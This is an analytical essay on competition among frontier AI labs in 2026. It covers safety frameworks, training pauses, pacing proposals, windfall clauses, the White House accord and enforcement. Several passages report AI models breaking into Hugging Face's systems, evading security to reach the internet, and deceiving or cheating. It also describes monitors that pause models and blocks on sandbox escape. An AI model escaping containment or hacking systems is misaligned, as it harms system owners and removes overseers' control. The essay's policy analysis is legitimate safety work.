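The table omits the case most central to this subject, in which Anthropic has a close competitor that it considers careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. Each additional capable competitor also makes the two promises to delay less likely to apply, because one close rival would cancel the first and one careless rival would cancel the second. If each competitor had an independent 80 percent chance of showing that its risks were contained, two competitors would both do so 64 percent of the time, but five would all do so only 33 percent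 of the time.

Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it might still pause even when none of these promises applied. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company's leaders at the time would make that decision under whatever pressure the competition then creates.

#### Google DeepMind

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), Google DeepMind writes that some of its protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This claim concerns how well the protections work, and Google DeepMind does not say that it will drop them if others refuse to adopt them. Its chief executive went further in public around the time of Anthropic's February change, when he and Amodei both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation,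 Semafor reported.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk. It may also judge its protection against theft adequate if that protection matches what others apply to similar models.

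This argument about added risk makes most sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever model refuses least, so strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a laxer model is available. The argument makes much less sense for misalignment. A rival's misaligned system doesn't make a company's own system less likely to escape control, and two such systems may be more dangerous than one. Google DeepMind seems to recognise the difference. Misalignment is one of its main concerns for models that could automate AI research, and it does not list rivals' weaker safeguards among the considerations for accepting the risk of deploying them. It still allows the comparison for protection against theft.

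These rules show what the companies permit themselves to do, and the companies wrote them for regulators, customers and critics as well as their own staff. Their actual behavior could be better or worse.

### Releases made in a hurry

In the best-known case, Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but kept it from general release, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023. Google had also been holding back a chatbot, LaMDA, partly out of concern about false and offensive answers. It announced a public chatbot called Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and its first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error.

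Google and Anthropic were waiting, OpenAI went ahead, and both followed within months. The loop predicts this, but Google's need to protect its search business is a simpler explanation that fits its behavior at least as well. Anthropic's wait evidently did not prevent the race, and the company may have given up an early commercial lead by waiting. We can't tell from these events whether Claude was ready for the public in 2022, or how much longer Anthropic would have waited if OpenAI had waited too.

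In the other case, The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 two years earlier. OpenAI's new framework relied on automated tests supplemented by more detailed reviews, so some of the time saved could have come from better tools, and shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse. To blame competition, one would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether it would have kept them if no rival had been close. There is also no clear sign that rivals shortened their own reviews in response.

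These cases are weak evidence for the full loop. In both, companies moved faster while competition was growing, but neither case establishes that anyone hurried to protect the world from a less careful developer.

### Training that companies delayed

The examples of restraint from 2026 are more recent and better documented.

| When | Company | What it delayed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
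| August | OpenAI | Some advanced training | Two weeks | Its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| Disclosed around September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents in late July, one during a British government test |
| November | Anthropic | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

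#### The pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave another reason besides the break-in: early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

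Anthropic announced its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI's statement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to show which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. If that is right, each company's restraint made the other's easier. That would be the opposite of what happened in the experiment, where participants copied a rival's unsafe moves.

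Both companies appear to have used the time to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in time. Constantin estimates that this monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power, which a company under overwhelming pressure to hurry would probably not accept as a continuing requirement. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model when it seems to be trying to escape its test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

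But the pauses were short, covered only some of the training, and came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. More than 1,100 AI company employees had also just signed an open letter asking for a way to slow development if necessary, and some observers thought the letter had directly led to the pauses. Kaplan signed the letter five months after he had defended dropping Anthropic's promise to pause alone. The two positions are consistent if he wants to slow down only when others do too.

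Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security measures and gained access to the internet. OpenAI has also said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the two companies' plans to slow down.

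#### Anthropic's six weeks

No incident forced Anthropic to choose the November delay. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then. He said the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

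*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, six weeks is about half of it. A developer that expected to lose everything by falling behind would be unlikely to give up that much, so either Anthropic will accept a longer delay than the most pessimistic models of competition imply, or this delay hurt the company less than its length suggests.

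The six-week delay may set the model back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic did not say that it would stop research, and a company can use the time to improve its training methods and then start with a better plan. On the other hand, moving more than 100 people away from the teams that build models probably slows the company for longer than the delay.

Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. InfoQ reports that it postponed the public release of some new models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. The limit on internal use is especially relevant because withholding a model only from customers causes much less delay. Anthropic's decision earlier in the year to keep Claude Mythos from the public may have had that weakness. Anthropic will now also wait 14 days after training each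 model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and shared safety standards for stronger models. They supported the general aim but did not announce a matching delay. Five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether any competitor had slowed down or was using the six weeks to catch up.

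Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day, according to Ortutay. This is weak evidence against the idea that markets force AI companies to hurry, because it covers only one day's trading. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that the company had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have moved the price.

Amodei's reasons are also hard to check from outside. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The company may have wanted to answer its critics, to win support for new laws, or to fix security problems that would have delayed the training anyway. Many of the users InfoQ quotes dismissed the announcement as theatre and expected internal research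 to continue as before. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, is more careful. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious.

### Why companies hurry

Even where competition clearly makes a company hurry, it may be a different kind of competition from the one in the loop. In September 2026, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, gave several reasons why AI companies hurry in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, but he also points to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for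 a slowdown. Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

National rivalry is another reason to hurry, and Amodei cites it as part of his case against a full pause. Someone who fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first might hurry even if Chinese developers were as careful about alignment as Anthropic, because they are worried about who controls the technology. In the race models, this motive is enmity rather than distrust.

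In principle, the motives lead to different behaviour. A company that hurries because it distrusts a rival's safety work should slow down when the rival shows that its system is safe. Such evidence would make little difference to a company that wants the rival's customers, and none to one that wants its own country to win. The second promise in Anthropic's appendix would be a good test, since it requires the company to match its competitors' protections once all of them can make a strong case for safety. Nobody outside the companies has seen that condition met.

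Most of the evidence concerns the third of the four links, that developers accept less delay because of their rivals. The strongest support comes from Anthropic, which removed a promise to wait from its policy and named its competitors as the reason. That is harder to attribute to other causes than a fast release is. There is much less evidence on the fourth link, that the world ends up with less safe systems. The companies had serious incidents in 2026, but nobody can say how many a slower industry would have avoided.

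There is also very little evidence about how the number of competitors affects behavior. The experiment always had two. The number of AI companies has changed slowly, along with the power of the models, the money at stake and the attention of governments, and there is no second AI industry with fewer companies to compare. Anthropic's willingness to wait changed more quickly. It gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, then paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in November. It faced roughly the same rivals the whole time, so something other than their number must account for most of that change.

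A likely reason for the pauses is what the companies learned about their own models. In the earlier stopping example, a developer that discovers its system is twice as dangerous as it thought waits about 14 months longer. If it concludes that its rivals' systems are also twice as dangerous, the two effects cancel and it waits no longer than before. OpenAI and Anthropic should have learned something about each other as well as themselves from the summer's incidents, so on this reasoning alone they might not have paused. But the incidents also exposed particular faults that each company could repair in a few weeks. When a short delay removes a lot of risk, even a developer with many close rivals has good reason to take it.

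## Rules and agreements that would let developers wait longer

A developer that pauses alone can choose only how far it is willing to fall behind its rivals. Most proposals for longer delays try to reduce what it would lose by waiting. Some would reduce the number of rivals or the reward for beating them, some would give developers better reasons to trust one another, and the most ambitious would put the same limit on everyone.

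### Fewer rivals

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

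In the earlier stopping example, a developer with three rivals waits about 20 months and deploys at a 15 percent risk. If one rival dropped out, the developer would wait about 25 months and deploy at 11 percent. If the former rival also helped, speeding up the developer's safety work from 5 to 6 percent a month, the developer would deploy after 23 months at 10 percent. Help from a former rival can thus make the system safer with a slightly shorter delay than if the rival only dropped out.

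OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the promise, and little seems to oblige it to. OpenAI itself judges whether another project is close to building AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and careful enough to deserve help. The leading companies are within a few months of one another, so each can believe it will build AGI first. And if Zarkesh is right that a company in a race has a motive to think badly of its rivals, OpenAI may never find one that qualifies.

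The Charter came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The approach came out of a crisis in OpenAI's leadership, so it is weak evidence of how the Charter would work in a race.

A merger removes a rival more reliably than a promise does. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. But the model assumes that each lab has the same number of chips regardless of how many labs there are. A merged company would have both labs' chips and could use some of them to go faster.

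In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers the extreme case, a single project that would end the race among Western companies. Such a project might also have a longer lead over China, which it could spend on safety. But a national project could alarm China into racing harder. The effect on security is unclear, because one project is easier to guard but also a more attractive target for spies. Forethought leans against centralising, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power in a few hands, with no competitor to check it. It would rather people worked on making either arrangement go well.

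Merging developers into a single project would improve safety more if their leaders mostly fear each other, because the merger would remove most of the pressure to rush. If they mostly fear China, the merged project would still have a rival three to eight months behind it, and the project's own government may care more about keeping that lead than using it to take more time on safety.

### A smaller prize for finishing first

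Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) illustrates this with a schedule like an income tax. A company gives away none of its annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. One percent of world output is now more than a trillion dollars a year, so the promise costs a company almost nothing unless it makes profits on a scale that no company has yet reached.

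The windfall clause was mainly a proposal for sharing the benefits of AI, but it also makes winning less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to a model of competing developers. They found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. Firms that learned each other's capabilities after joining rarely wanted to withdraw.

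Gan's model gives an idea of how large the donation would have to be. In it, the prize is worth three times a lab's basic business. If the winner had to give two thirds of the prize to outsiders, the part it kept would be worth as much as the basic business, or a quarter of the industry's value instead of half. Gan calculates that three racing labs would then put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

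O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes much less than two thirds. Under it, a company whose profits equaled 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. If that reduced Gan's prize by a tenth, the hurdle would fall only from 8.3 to 7.9 percent a month. The hurdle would not change if a clause took the same fraction of every lab's whole value, including the part that doesn't depend on winning.

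Another weakness is that the clause covers only money, so a developer that wants to win in order to shape the future would keep most of what it is racing for. That developer might still mind a rival's victory less if the rival had promised to spend its windfall on the public, which would lower enmity a little.

Companies can also drop such promises. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, before they had applied. Such a promise is easy to make when huge profits seem unlikely, but companies face more pressure to drop it as those profits become plausible.

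### Grounds for trusting a rival

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were among the first to treat safety among AI companies as a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leaves all of them worse off. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each company should:

- expect the others to cooperate (high trust)
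- gain a lot if all of them cooperate (shared upside)
- lose little if it cooperates and the others don't (low exposure)
- gain little by exploiting the others' cooperation (low advantage)
- expect to do badly if nobody cooperates (shared downside)

The earlier stag hunt, with its 20 percent risk of catastrophe, can illustrate these. There, a developer needed to see at least a 44 percent chance that its rival would wait too. Changing any one payoff by 4 points lowers that figure:

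| Condition | Change in payoff | Chance of the rival waiting that the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| Shared upside | Both wait: 0 to 4 | 36% |
| Low advantage | Builds alone: −10 to −14 | 36% |
| Low exposure | Waits alone: −26 to −22 | 29% |
| Shared downside | Both build: −18 to −22 | 29% |

In this case, protecting a developer that waits alone helps more than rewarding two that wait together. The table omits high trust because trust raises a developer's estimate of the chance that the other will wait, without lowering the chance it needs to justify waiting.

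Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to create these conditions. Companies and researchers can correct mistaken beliefs about the race, such as an exaggerated idea of a rival's hostility. Companies can also work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight, and support incentives for meeting common standards. These measures work best between developers who want to cooperate but doubt that the others will, and they do little about a rival that doesn't believe in the danger.

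### One limit for everyone

A common rule can work even if developers don't trust each other's motives, provided that they trust the enforcement. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it favored a pause, but only if several well-resourced labs near the frontier in multiple countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). The following month *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

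Signing the letter did not commit anyone to a particular speed, so even someone who wanted AI development to stop could sign it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who says that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's".

#### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and spent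 it on alignment. In Gan's model, this amounts to a claim that the value of a month of delay has risen.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
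2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay, but a company gives up nothing by supporting a common limit until someone imposes one. In June, Scientific American quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down", and his endorsement in September doesn't yet prove it wrong.

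In the November essay, Amodei turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability isn't enough by itself, partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

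#### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

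That difference is unusually direct evidence for the third link of the loop. Anthropic, with the same beliefs about the danger in both cases, will wait 14 days alone but says it would accept 60 to 90 days under a rule that bound its rivals. If both figures are sincere, competition removes about four fifths of the wait. The figures may not be entirely comparable, because Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it, and people who want a law often ask for more than they expect to get.

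A wait of 90 days delays the next model by less than 90 days, because research continues with the older models. Suppose each new model makes research *g* times as fast as the one before it. A wait of *w* days then costs *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days, as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Over six generations, the waits add up to:

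| Wait per generation | New model speeds research up 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 56 days | 76 days |
| 60 days | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |

The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is doing most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow them. At 14 days, it gains less than three months in any of these cases. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and that the driver should stop.

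Even the full 90 days may not be enough. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delays arrival by up to 12 months still leaves a 47 percent risk. Companies could also weaken the rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of which produces a model that counts as much stronger, so regulators would have to add up the improvements since the last wait.

#### OpenAI's proposal

Unlike a waiting period, the limit on AI's abilities that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 would let companies move as fast as they liked until they reached it. No company would then fall behind by staying there. The limit would protect people without anyone having to measure speed if most of the danger lies beyond it, but it would come too late for any danger below it.

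Either kind of rule needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI's published pretraining losses are one candidate, and they follow a model's progress more smoothly than test scores do. But OpenAI measured them on its own code, according to its post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), so a regulator could not compare companies until they all measured loss on the same text. A company could also improve its models after pretraining without changing the loss.

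#### Bills in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how directly they affect a developer's delay:

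| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Delays only models that the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Removes the advantage of releasing an unsafe model first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could limit speed directly |

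A law that required approval before release would still let a company use an unreleased model to build its next one, unless the law also restricted internal use.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule, and one Republican supports it. But most of its measures would start 18 months after the law passed, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's scenario. If AI speeds up its own development that quickly, Congress would have to pass the law before the takeoff began for those measures to apply during it.

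### The White House accord

The US government's main agreement with the industry so far leaves speed alone. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
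2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards. In the text Gan quotes, they say they are "committed to doing this" and that the four steps might eventually become law. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

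Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

#### Audits without a speed limit

Gan asks what the accord could achieve if it worked well. The audits can't change how much a lab gains by going faster, but they might make it do more safety research. Gan therefore raises every lab's safety share and lets the three labs choose their speed again. (The takeoff periods for the higher shares below follow from his formulas.)

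| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 17 months | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% | 4% |

Five times as much computing power for safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. If the labs had kept to their original pace, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction.

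The labs speed up because more safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove. At the old pace, a month of delay no longer meets the 8.3 percent hurdle that a racing lab sets. At a 25 percent safety share, the labs put everything else into capability research and leave nothing for customers, which no real company would do, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figures.

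If the scenario were right, a drop from 75 to 54 percent would still be a large improvement, but a common rule achieves far more, even with the original amount of safety research. Even if the law required the four layers, each lab would still choose its own speed.

The model may understate the value of audits because it counts them only as a source of extra safety research. Gan notes that it doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. If an auditor found a dangerous fault, the company might hold back an AI model, as happened after the incidents of summer 2026. Auditors could also tell each company whether its rivals are keeping to a slower pace, which would make voluntary pacing easier. The companies would have to share the results, though, and the accord has no provision for that.

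### Objections to a common rule

#### It protects the companies already in front

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that his company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, so the objection counts against the accord more than against a law. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Skeptics had read Anthropic's June statement similarly, since it came days after the company filed confidentially for its share offering.

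Whether a rule protects the leader depends on how it works. If it holds every company to the same speed, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the rule lasts. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier hurts the leader most, because a follower can use its new model immediately while the leader waits. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators burden small companies more than large ones. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but then the rule would not cover a small developer with a powerful model.

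#### It may break competition law

An agreement among rivals to hold back better products resembles the agreements that competition law exists to prevent. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns.

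Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to some agreements than to others. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan thinks his results support treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though they don't prove that an exemption would be harmless. A company could, for example, use meetings about safety to learn its rivals' commercial plans. A law that sets the limit itself largely avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies are then obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

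#### Some developers would be outside it

A US law would not bind Chinese companies, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In Gan's model, a rule that holds only the leading country's labs to the common pace lets a foreign rival overtake them in less than 14 months.

The 60-to-90-day wait is less exposed to this problem because it is much shorter. One wait delays a leader by at most three months, and the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind. Six waits of 90 days could delay it by 6 to 16 months, which could use up the whole lead. The leader may lose less of its lead if the followers depend on distillation, because a slower leader gives them less to copy.

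Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and export controls. This approach keeps the American lead long enough to use some of it for safety, but it also gives China a reason to see American pacing proposals as part of a contest, which may make the third step of the plan harder.

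Progress between the governments has been uneven. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November, after talks with President Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). None of these steps limits how fast either country's developers go.

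#### Companies could cheat

When its rivals all keep to the same pace, a company that secretly goes faster gains an advantage over all of them at once. With three labs in Gan's contest, a secret head start of six months raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent, and a head start of a year raises it to 55 percent.

A rough calculation suggests that enforcement would not have to be perfect. If a lab caught cheating loses its chance of the prize, cheating to gain a six-month head start stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 24 percent. For a one-year head start, the threshold is about 40 percent. The calculation leaves out the added danger and the value of earlier profits. It also assumes that someone can impose the penalty, which is realistic for a company under a government's authority but much less so for a foreign state.

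Large data centers are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what happens in them. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need to know which model a company's researchers are using and for what. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's first experience with this shows that evidence that would convince rivals a company is keeping to the agreed pace may also help them build better models. In November, the evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. An evaluator could see everything and publish only a verdict, but the other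 companies would then have to trust the evaluator.
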